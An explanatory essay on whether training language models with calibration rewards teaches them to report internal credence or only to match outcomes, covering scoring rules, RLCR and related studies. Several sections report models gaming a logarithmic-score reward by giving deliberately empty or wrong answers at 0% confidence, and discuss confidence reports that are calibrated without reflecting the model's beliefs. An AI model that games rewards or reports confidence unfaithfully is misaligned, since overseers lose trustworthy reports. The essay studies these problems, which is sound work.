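# Whether rewarding calibrated confidence trains language models to report their beliefs or only to match outcomes

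## Calibration, belief and the two things training could teach

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers can train one to attach to each answer a number for how likely that answer is to be right. Researchers call this number the model's stated confidence. It tends to be too high, and one remedy is to score it during training against whether the answer is right, then adjust the model to improve the scores.

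In a single step of such training, the model is asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It writes out some reasoning, answers "Michio Sugeno" and adds "80%". A checking program compares the name with the stored answer and records 1 for a match or 0 for a miss. The reward depends on that record and on how far the 80% is from it. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 20,000 questions.

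The training succeeds by its own measure if about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right, and nobody examines how the network arrives at that number. The number may come from the same internal state that led the model to answer Sugeno. It may also come from a rule of thumb learned in training, such as that the model usually does well on questions about engineering prizes. That rule would give 80% whether or not the network held any information about Sugeno.

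### Where the answer and the number come from

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A decoding procedure picks one token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product over its tokens:

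$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every answer therefore has a probability that anyone with access to the model's outputs can compute. They can use the probability of a single token, of the whole sequence, or of the sequence corrected for its length. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that this choice can change whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks like the better signal, even for identical answers.

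The network generates "80%" as text, just as it generates the name. The probability it assigns to the token "80", perhaps 0.4, is only the probability of writing "80" at that point. The architecture doesn't link the numeral to the probability of the name, so any link has to come from training.

In practice, models' stated confidence is only loosely related to their token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 openly available models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the token probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was higher, at 0.48, between averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, but those averages are little help in deciding which particular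 answer to doubt. In the tests reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token probability on the same questions.

Some of this disagreement follows from what token probabilities measure. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that these probabilities apply to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. A model that is certain of a price may split its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10", so that each looks doubtful. Reasoning can instead raise the probability of an answer. Once a model has written "so it must be Sugeno" in its working, the name is almost sure to follow, which is how Damani and colleagues explain the inflated answer-token probabilities in their experiments. Many models also keep their stated numbers in a narrow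 band near the top of the scale, and a model that writes "9" for everything cannot express any differences in its internal confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that information about accuracy and stated confidence lie along almost perpendicular directions in the models' activations, so either could vary without the other.

### What calibration measures

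A model has outcome calibration if, among the answers to which it gives confidence *r*, a fraction *r* are correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = r) = r$$

Of 100 answers marked "80%", for example, 80 should be right. Real data never fit this exactly, so researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with weights for bin size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With *N* answers in all and bins *B*₁ to *B*ₘ,

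$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and 75% of them are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence and half of them are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Discrimination is separate from calibration and describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Sharpness describes how far the stated confidences move from the overall success rate towards 0 and 1. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is calibrated but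 has no sharpness.

A made-up example shows how reporting beliefs can differ from matching outcomes. Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 60 right, 45 of the first 50 and 15 of the last 50.

| Stated confidence, first 50 / last 50 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 30% | 0 | 0.81 |
| 99% / 80% | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The model in the top row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) notes this possibility in its survey of the field. The model in the bottom row is badly overconfident, yet it ranks its answers as well as the model in the second row. ECE may also fall during training merely because accuracy rises, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) observes. For example,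 a model that always writes "95%" looks better calibrated as it gets more questions right.

Damani and colleagues' results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, follow the same pattern as the last two rows. When they rewarded a model for correctness alone, its stated confidences had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, so they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones no better than chance. Its answer-token probabilities had nearly the same ECE, 0.36, but an AUROC of 0.72. The model they trained for calibration stated confidences with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, so these distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well as the other model's token probabilities did. We would expect this if training had taught the model to report a signal like the one in those probabilities, but a separate rule using equally informative cues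 would produce the same figures.

None of these measures refers to what the model believes, and most research uses only them. Of the 159 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey, 146 evaluate uncertainty against correctness, and six evaluate faithfulness, meaning agreement between two uncertainty signals from the same model. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that calibration to accuracy and faithfulness to internal uncertainty can diverge, for instance when the internal uncertainty predicts accuracy poorly.

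### Internal credence and how to estimate it

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Some regard credences as only a mathematical summary of an agent's choices, while others regard them as real states that, together with the agent's desires, cause those choices. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models mean real states, because a mere summary could give no insight into how the model works. They think it plausible that language models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive.

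Internal credence is the degree of belief that governs which answer a model gives and how it acts on that answer. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they rely on four proxies, each with a weakness.

Token probabilities are the most common measure of a model's credences. But credences attach to propositions, and Keeling and Street show how hard it is to derive them from the probabilities of tokens. One could ask a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and take the probability of "Yes" as its credence. Since "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm, their probabilities have to be added. Some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the sum has to be divided by the total for yes-like and no-like tokens. That still leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which do express an attitude, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability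 of "probably" into one number. Rewording the question also changes all these probabilities.

Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If 95 of 100 runs give Fincher, the estimate is 95%. The count depends on settings the user picks, above all the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before sampling. A low enough temperature makes almost any model look sure. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, which removes the arbitrariness, though they see no established reason why the frequencies should reflect the model's credences even then. Liang and colleagues give an example of a possible mismatch, in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result while its internal state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

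A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some quantity from them. Of the 41 methods in Liang and colleagues' survey that read a model's hidden states, 34 fit the estimate to labels from outside the model, most often to whether the answer was correct. A probe trained on correctness picks up whatever predicts it, so it may not settle whether the model's stated confidence reports a belief or only matches outcomes. Keeling and Street point out that if a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could predict truth from those desires without detecting any belief.

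The last proxy is choice, such as whether a model answers or abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a method called steering, in which they added a "high confidence" direction to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. This made the model abstain less, and adding the opposite direction made it abstain more. Choices therefore carry information about credence, but they also depend on a threshold. A model with a credence of 0.6 will answer if its threshold is 0.5 but abstain if it is 0.7. Kumaran and colleagues left one model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, a rate too low to reveal much about how sure it was.

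In their decoding work, token probabilities and stated confidence both looked like partial readings of a richer internal state, so representing the model's credence as a single number is probably a simplification. The simplification is useful as long as the proxies roughly agree. Where they disagree, anyone claiming that stated confidence matches "the model's belief" needs to specify which proxy they mean.

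### The hypotheses

Write *x* for the question, *y* for the answer, *c* for the internal credence in that answer and *r* for the stated confidence.

Under belief-tracking, *r* depends causally on *c* and changes with it, even on questions unlike the training data. Training has taught the model to convert a state it already uses, *c*, into a number, *r* = *f*(*c*).

Under output matching, *r* comes from a separate reporting policy, *r* = *g*(*x*, *y*). Training has fitted this policy to the record of right and wrong answers, and *c* is not one of its inputs. Suppose a model gets 80% of film questions right and 40% of questions about prizes. A policy that reports "80%" for films and "40%" for prizes has an ECE of zero and an AUROC above one half, without using any information about the particular film or prize.

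The two differ in whether the model's reported confidence comes from its credence *c* or directly from cues in the text. The formulas alone do not show this difference, because the network computes *c* from the same text that *g* uses. It shows when something changes the credence but not the cues, or the reverse. A real model could also do some of each, relying on its credence for familiar kinds of question and on cues elsewhere.

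This difference determines whether we can trust a model's reported confidence on questions without labels, such as economic forecasts or open scientific problems. A report of the model's credence is as informative as the credence itself, but a rule fitted to outcomes is informative only if its cues still predict success as they did in training.

Lin and colleagues saw at the outset that "a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual" without sharing that individual's beliefs, and they called this a kind of dishonesty. They thought such imitation unlikely in a model that stays well calibrated on diverse questions after training, as GPT-3 did to a moderate degree in their arithmetic experiment. They also noted that GPT-3's abilities differ so much from a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not make it calibrated. For example, GPT-3 beat most people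 on a computer-security quiz but was much worse at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7.

The second argument is sound against the idea that GPT-3 imitates a human. It is weaker against the idea that GPT-3 imitates a well-informed observer who has watched it work and knows which kinds of problem it gets wrong, because correctness labels contain exactly what such an observer would learn. The argument from diversity is stronger, but how much it shows depends on how different the new questions are and whether simple cues still work on them.

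### When training changes the credence

Training may change the model's credence as well as its report, though both hypotheses assume that it changes only the report. The same weights produce the answer and the number, so an update that lowers the number may also change how strongly the network favours the answer. In this case, which we can call changed credence, the report may be faithful to a belief that training created.

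With other kinds of belief too, training on what a model reports can evidently change more than its reports. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models on what a person with a certain belief might tell a counsellor. The models then chose that belief more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting, including settings without the counsellor, and their behaviour shifted on unrelated tasks.

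The evidence is mixed on whether calibration training changes only how models report confidence. Ma and colleagues found that rewarding correctness and calibration together reduced accuracy on competition mathematics compared with rewarding correctness alone, so the confidence reward was affecting the answers. They address this by giving the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separate rewards. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on HotpotQA was only slightly lower with the calibration reward, at 62.1% against 63.0%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy hardly changed, from 0.345 to 0.358, and attributes the gain to a late stage of processing that translates an existing signal into words. Stable accuracy is only weak evidence for that explanation, because a model can start getting some questions wrong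 and others right, and its credence in an answer can fall a long way before another answer overtakes it.

We can tell the three possibilities apart by checking whether the model's answer or action changes when its reported confidence does. This requires two comparisons, one between the model before and after training and one within the trained model.

| | Same question, before and after training | Trained model, credence pushed up or down |
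|---|---|---|
| Belief-tracking | Report changes; answers and choices stay | Report and choices move together |
| Output matching | Report changes; answers and choices stay | Choices move; report stays |
| Changed credence | Report changes, and answers or choices change with it | Either pattern, depending on how the model forms its report |

The first comparison detects a change in credence but does not distinguish belief-tracking from output matching. The second comparison distinguishes them if the experimenter can change the credence without giving the reporting policy a new cue. For instance, adding a helpful document to the prompt may raise the credence, but the document's presence is also a cue that answers tend to be right.

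Work on a different trait shows that the test can fail in practice. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), steering with directions that represent a risk-taking disposition moved models' self-descriptions beyond the control range in 31 of 40 cases but did not reliably make the models take more risks. Steering with directions derived from the models' own choices changed their behaviour but barely changed their self-descriptions.

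## What a scoring-rule reward pays for

Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding only correct answers, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* on average whether the model writes "99%" or "5%" next to it, so nothing in the training corrects the stated confidence.

The same reward encourages guessing. "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of success does better on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves this for every grading scheme that gives only 1 or 0 and gives no credit for abstaining. This holds even if the model is unsure how the grader will judge, because some answer always has a positive chance of earning the point.

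Damani and colleagues found that a model they trained only for correctness stated confidence between 85% and 100% on every dataset, although only 54% of its answers to unfamiliar kinds of question were right. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, only because about 90% of its answers there happened to be correct.

### The best report under a Brier reward

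Their remedy, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a penalty from the reward for correctness. With *a* for the outcome, 1 or 0, and *r* again for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = a - (r - a)^2$$

The penalty is the Brier score. At 80% confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong answer gets −0.64. At 10% confidence, a correct answer gets only 0.19 and a wrong answer gets −0.01.

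For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-r)^2 - (1-p)r^2 = p^2 - (r-p)^2$$

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p*. If *p* is 0.8, reporting 80% gives an average reward of 0.64, reporting 100% gives 0.60 and reporting 50% gives 0.55. Scores whose average is highest when *r* = *p* are called proper scoring rules. Some natural-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between *r* and *a*, the average penalty would be a straight line in *r*, and a model with an 80% chance of being right would do best by reporting 100%.

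When the report is accurate, the average reward is *p*², where *p* is the answer's chance of success. An answer with an 80% chance earns 0.64 on average and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36, so the model still gains by giving the answer more likely to succeed.

Once the model has written "Michio Sugeno", the answer is either right or wrong, and a training question yields a single 0 or 1. A *p* of 0.8 can therefore only be a success rate over many cases that the network treats alike when it writes its number. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, attributing the uncertainty to a predictor with limited information or computing power. A network that tells more cases apart can report numbers closer to 0 and 1 and remain calibrated. The best report therefore depends on the information used to produce it, which the formula doesn't specify.

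### When a wrong answer earns more

The reward needs its correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, an accurate confidence report receives −*p*(1−*p*) on average, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and certainly wrong answers are easy to produce. When Damani and colleagues used the penalty alone to train a model that could already reason, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy and ECE were both zero.

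Adding a reward for correctness solves this problem for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives ln *r* for a correct answer and ln(1−*r*) for a wrong one, and its best report is also *r* = *p*. With a correctness reward of 1 on top, an accurate report earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The expected reward is 0 at *p* = 0 but about −0.19 at *p* = 0.5, and it stays negative until *p* reaches about 0.65. A model with an even chance of being right would therefore get a higher expected reward by writing a nonsense answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

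The difference between the two scores comes down to a slope. Let *S*(*r*, *a*) be the penalty and λ the reward for a correct answer. As *p* increases, the average reward for an accurate report changes at the rate

$$\lambda - [S(p,1) - S(p,0)]$$

For the Brier score, the bracket is 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough to keep the slope from going negative. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1−*p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no fixed reward for correctness is enough.

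Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game with five options whose probabilities were unknown. The model saw up to five past draws, then could either predict the next one or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it almost always gave the invalid answer, and its accuracy was 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02. The logarithmic score did not cause this failure in question answering on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

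Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find it on ordinary datasets. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on HotpotQA questions with some of the source passages removed. The table gives the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
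| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty makes an answer that is certain to be wrong the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.5, and the logarithmic score does the same below 0.65. Accuracy fell further under the logarithmic score, and the losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, as we would expect if the model gave up when it was unlikely to be right. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards brought accuracy to almost zero. Reducing the weight on the logarithmic score to about 0.19 restored normal accuracy, because the slope is then positive for every *p* above 1/203.

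### Other rewards with the same best report

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to exclude the answer from the training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use the logarithmic score to reward only the model's confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model writes its answer first, and the training treats that answer as fixed text, so choosing a worse answer brings no benefit. The researchers also keep the corresponding probability slightly away from 0 and 1, since the logarithm of zero is infinite.

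They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. They define their target as the likelihood of being correct given the model's "internal knowledge state" and interpret the result as the model learning to express information it already held. Their proof shows that the best report equals the probability of success. It does not show that the model must consult its internal knowledge state, because the reward depends only on the reported number and whether the answer was judged correct.

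Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, reach the same target without reinforcement learning. Their method looks at the probabilities the model assigns to each of the 101 tokens from "0" to "100" at the point where it is about to write its confidence. If *q*ᵢ is the probability of writing *i*, rescaled so that the 101 probabilities sum to 1, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(a - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

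This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write. For a given chance of success, the average penalty is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest that chance. If an answer is right two times in three, the model minimizes the penalty by always writing "67".

Training with ConfTuner on HotpotQA lowered ECE on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. The loss has the same minimum for both models, so we can't use a proof about the minimum to predict how close training will get to it. The trained models could also express confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", and these words separated right answers from wrong ones better than the words of models trained with competing methods. So the models had learned more than a habit of writing certain digits, though a model that followed a rule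 for judging difficulty from cues could also switch to words.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision whether to answer. Suppose a user wants an answer only if the model's chance *p* of being right is at least *t*. A suitable reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, because answering has the higher expected reward exactly when *p* is above *t*.

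They first tried a version of this in which the prompt told the model the threshold. It worked poorly, with the model's refusals hardly depending on the threshold and too many refusals even when errors carried no penalty. So they had the model state a confidence *r* instead, and calculated what a user would earn by accepting the answer when *r* is at least *t* and rejecting it otherwise. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

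$$\text{correct: } r + \int_r^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 1-(1-r)^2 \qquad \text{wrong: } -r + \int_r^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -r^2$$

These are exactly the rewards in RLCR. The Brier reward therefore equals the average usefulness of the model's stated confidence to users with every possible tolerance for error. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a form of logarithmic score. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, every smooth reward that encourages both accurate reports and best-effort answers is an average of this kind.

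A model learns much less from training with a single threshold. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a mistake, which could teach it at most whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. When they then asked it for confidences, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 with RLCR.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no previous instruction or reasoning training. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. Answering a question required two specific paragraphs, and a third of the questions included both, a third only one, and a third neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. For each question the algorithm sampled 32 responses and made those with above-average rewards more likely.

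The missing paragraphs should make the model less sure of its answer, but a rule that only checks whether the text mentions the right people and places would also predict fairly well whether the answer is right. Training on this data therefore rewards both ways of producing the confidence number.

The tests covered HotpotQA questions that came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and six datasets that the model had not trained on, including trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The table compares RLCR with other ways to get a confidence estimate.

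| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only model, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only model, token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only model, probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness-only model, classifier with log loss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
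| Correctness-only model, classifier with Brier loss | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR model, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness made calibration on new datasets worse than in the original model, while RLCR roughly halved the error. An ECE of 0.21 is still large. The AUROC is more informative here, because lowering every confidence could alone reduce the ECE.

The correctness-only model had not been trained to state its confidence, so the comparison might have been unfair. Damani and colleagues checked this by giving it the full RLCR instructions, including the request to analyse its uncertainty. Its ECE improved only slightly, to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the new datasets. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09 and 0.26. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement and the written analysis for a smaller part.

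The classifiers do output matching by construction. Each was a second 7-billion-parameter network that read the question and the first model's solution and predicted whether the answer was right. On HotpotQA they did nearly as well as RLCR. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the classifiers were better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67, and had the same ECE. A calibrated report on familiar questions can therefore be produced without access to the state of the model that answered.

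A further test suggests how the classifiers did this. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes on solutions with and without the RLCR model's written analysis of its uncertainty. The analysis helped the classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference to the one with 7 billion, which could apparently detect signs of a doubtful answer in the solution itself.

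### Coherence across samples

If confidences express beliefs, they should also be consistent with one another. A model should not be 70% confident in each of two different answers to a question with only one correct answer. Damani and colleagues sampled many responses to the same question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the totals for RLCR were close to 1. On the new datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than the correctness-only model's totals did. When the researchers held the answer fixed and sampled the uncertainty analysis repeatedly, the confidence usually changed little.

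The RLCR reward scores each answer separately, so training did not directly target this coherence. But the coherence is weak evidence that the model reports its beliefs, because any rule that correctly estimates each answer's chance of success will give mutually exclusive answers a total of at most 1. The totals above 1 on new datasets show that the estimates got worse there, but not what they were based on.

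In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model explicitly for this coherence. The model lists several candidate answers in one response and gives each a confidence, which is scored with a separate Brier penalty. It might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. When only one answer can be right, part of the reward depends on the confidences summing to no more than 100%. After such training, a coherent total may only mean that the model has learned the format.

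### Why the training might generalize

Damani and colleagues offer three guesses about why RLCR did better than the classifiers on new datasets. Writing about uncertainty may help the model reflect on its answer. Training may also make the confidence more robust, because the model has to keep adapting its reports as its ability changes. And since the same network solves the problem and judges the solution, it may be able to use the internal representations behind the answer when judging it.

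Their experiments bear on the guess about writing, since removing the analysis raised the ECE on new datasets from 0.21 to 0.26. They did not test the effect of changing ability. Shared representations are the explanation closest to belief-tracking, but they could also carry the topic of the question or how familiar its wording is. The probe in the table used the answering model's final layer and generalized poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53. This is weak evidence that the useful information is not easy to find there, since a linear probe on one layer can miss a lot.

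Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a similar pattern. On TriviaQA, a probe trained on their model's activations had an ECE of 0.019, slightly better than the model's stated confidence. On medical exam questions, which neither the probe nor the model was trained on, the stated confidence did better, with an ECE of 0.11 against the probe's 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.55. On CommonsenseQA, the stated confidence again had the higher AUROC, 0.64 against 0.54, but its ECE was 0.29, no better than before training.

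So a model's own trained report seems to transfer better than a predictor that researchers fit afterwards, as we would expect if the report depended on something about the model's knowledge that holds across subjects. But the methods being compared also differ in other ways. A probe is far simpler than a full network, and the answers that Damani and colleagues' classifiers rated came from a different model than the answers RLCR rated.

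Wu and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. Their training algorithm includes a critic, a network that learns to predict the reward a response will get. With a correctness reward, this amounts to predicting whether the answer is right. On hard mathematics problems like those in training, the critic's calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for stated confidence under the Brier reward. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.46 against 0.67), but the critic had the higher AUROC (0.73 against 0.70).

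The authors call the trained ability a transferable "meta-skill" because the model improved on SimpleQA even though it answered only 6% of the questions correctly. Its AUROC there rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But its calibration error was 0.46. With so few correct answers, that means its confidence averaged around 50%, so most of the overconfidence remained.

### Comparing the rewards

The choice among these rewards matters in practice, although in theory it should matter little because they all have their optimum at or near the true success rate. Tan and colleagues designed a series of proper rewards that differ in how they punish errors of the same size. The Brier score penalizes overstating the success rate by 20 points as much as understating it by 20 points, while other rewards in the series penalize one direction more than the other. Rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally produced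 more overconfident models. These differences would have disappeared if training had reached the optimum.

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and calibration work against each other during training. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness and rewarded only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held up, but the AUROC was just 0.53, and they suggest that training both abilities together may help each of them. Ma and colleagues calculate that the update that improves accuracy points partly in the opposite direction to the one that reduces calibration error. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a reward can have a single best outcome for both goals while individual steps towards it improve one and worsen the other.

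In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. Their method penalizes any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. They trained two models on mathematics and compared the method with earlier ones on other subjects.

| Method | ECE, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, Qwen3-8B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
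|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimator | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC has the lowest ECE for both models, but this may be partly because it lowers confidence in general. Its extra penalties make the reward highest when the model reports a confidence below its true success rate. With both penalties at full weight, the best report for an answer with a 50% chance of being right is 40%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so this bias reduces ECE there without improving the model's judgement of individual answers. RL-ARC's AUROC was no higher than RLCR's for Qwen2.5-7B and slightly higher for Qwen3-8B.

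On the mathematics tests, the separate estimator again distinguished right from wrong answers better than RLCR did. Its AUROC was 0.72 against RLCR's 0.58 for the older model, and 0.83 against 0.76 for the newer one.

### The term the rewards leave out

The rewards in this family depend on what the model reports and whether its answer was right. RL-ARC adds another report. None has a term for the internal credence *c*, which affects the reward only through the answer it leads the model to give. Two models that give the same answers and state the same confidences earn the same reward, however they arrive at those confidences.

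Answers and correctness labels are enough to train a model to assign confidence, even if the answers came from a different model. Li and colleagues, for example, used ConfTuner to calibrate the outputs of GPT-4o, whose internal workings they could not access.

The link between report and choice is much tighter in *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that picks from a list of options. The model draws its answer according to the probabilities it assigns them, and the reward is the outcome minus the probability of the option it drew. On average, this training pushes the probabilities in the same direction as a Brier loss would. The model chooses using the same probabilities that are scored, so it can't report one probability and choose by another. A language model that writes "80%" instead produces that number separately, after its answer.

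If a model's confidence reports *r* are calibrated, its average RLCR reward equals the average of *r*², which is the square of its accuracy plus the variance of its reports. At a given accuracy, the model can therefore increase its reward only by spreading its reports further apart while keeping them calibrated. If the reports are free to use any information, anything that predicts success can provide that spread.

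Suppose the model that gets 80% of film questions and 40% of prize questions right, with equal numbers of each, has a credence of 95% in every answer. Reporting that credence would earn about 0.24 on average. Reporting its overall success rate of 60% would earn 0.36, and reporting its success rate for each topic would earn 0.40, so in this case the reward favours output matching.

Now suppose that the credence is informative and divides the same answers into two equal groups, with 95% of the answers right in one and 25% in the other. A report based on the credence would earn 0.48, more than the topic rule. The highest-earning report would equal the credence only if the credence reflected everything that predicts success. If accuracy still differed between films and prizes within each group, a report that combined the credence with the topic would earn more than one based on either alone.

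## When a calibrated report must also track the model's credence

Suppose a model answers 50 questions on famous subjects and 50 on obscure ones, and its internal credence in each answer is either 0.9 or 0.4. On famous subjects, the credence is 0.9 for 40 answers and 0.4 for 10. On obscure subjects, it is 0.9 for 10 answers and 0.4 for 40. The credences are calibrated within each group, so 90% of the answers with credence 0.9 are right, as are 40% of those with credence 0.4. The model therefore gets 40 answers right on famous subjects and 25 on obscure ones.

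This model could report its confidence by one of three rules. Under the credence rule, it reports its credence. Under the subject rule, it reports its success rate on that kind of subject, 80% or 50%. Under the constant rule, it always reports its overall success rate, 65%.

| Rule | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 90% or 40% | 0 | 0.77 | 0.165 |
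| Subject | 80% or 50% | 0 | 0.66 | 0.205 |
| Constant | 65% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2275 |

All three rules are perfectly calibrated, so they have the same ECE, but their Brier scores differ. An accurate report of *q* receives an average Brier penalty of *q*(1−*q*). Under the credence rule, the average penalty is 0.09 per answer in one group and 0.24 in the other, for an overall average of 0.165.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a standard decomposition of the Brier score into two parts:

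$$\text{Brier} = \text{refinement} + \text{calibration}$$

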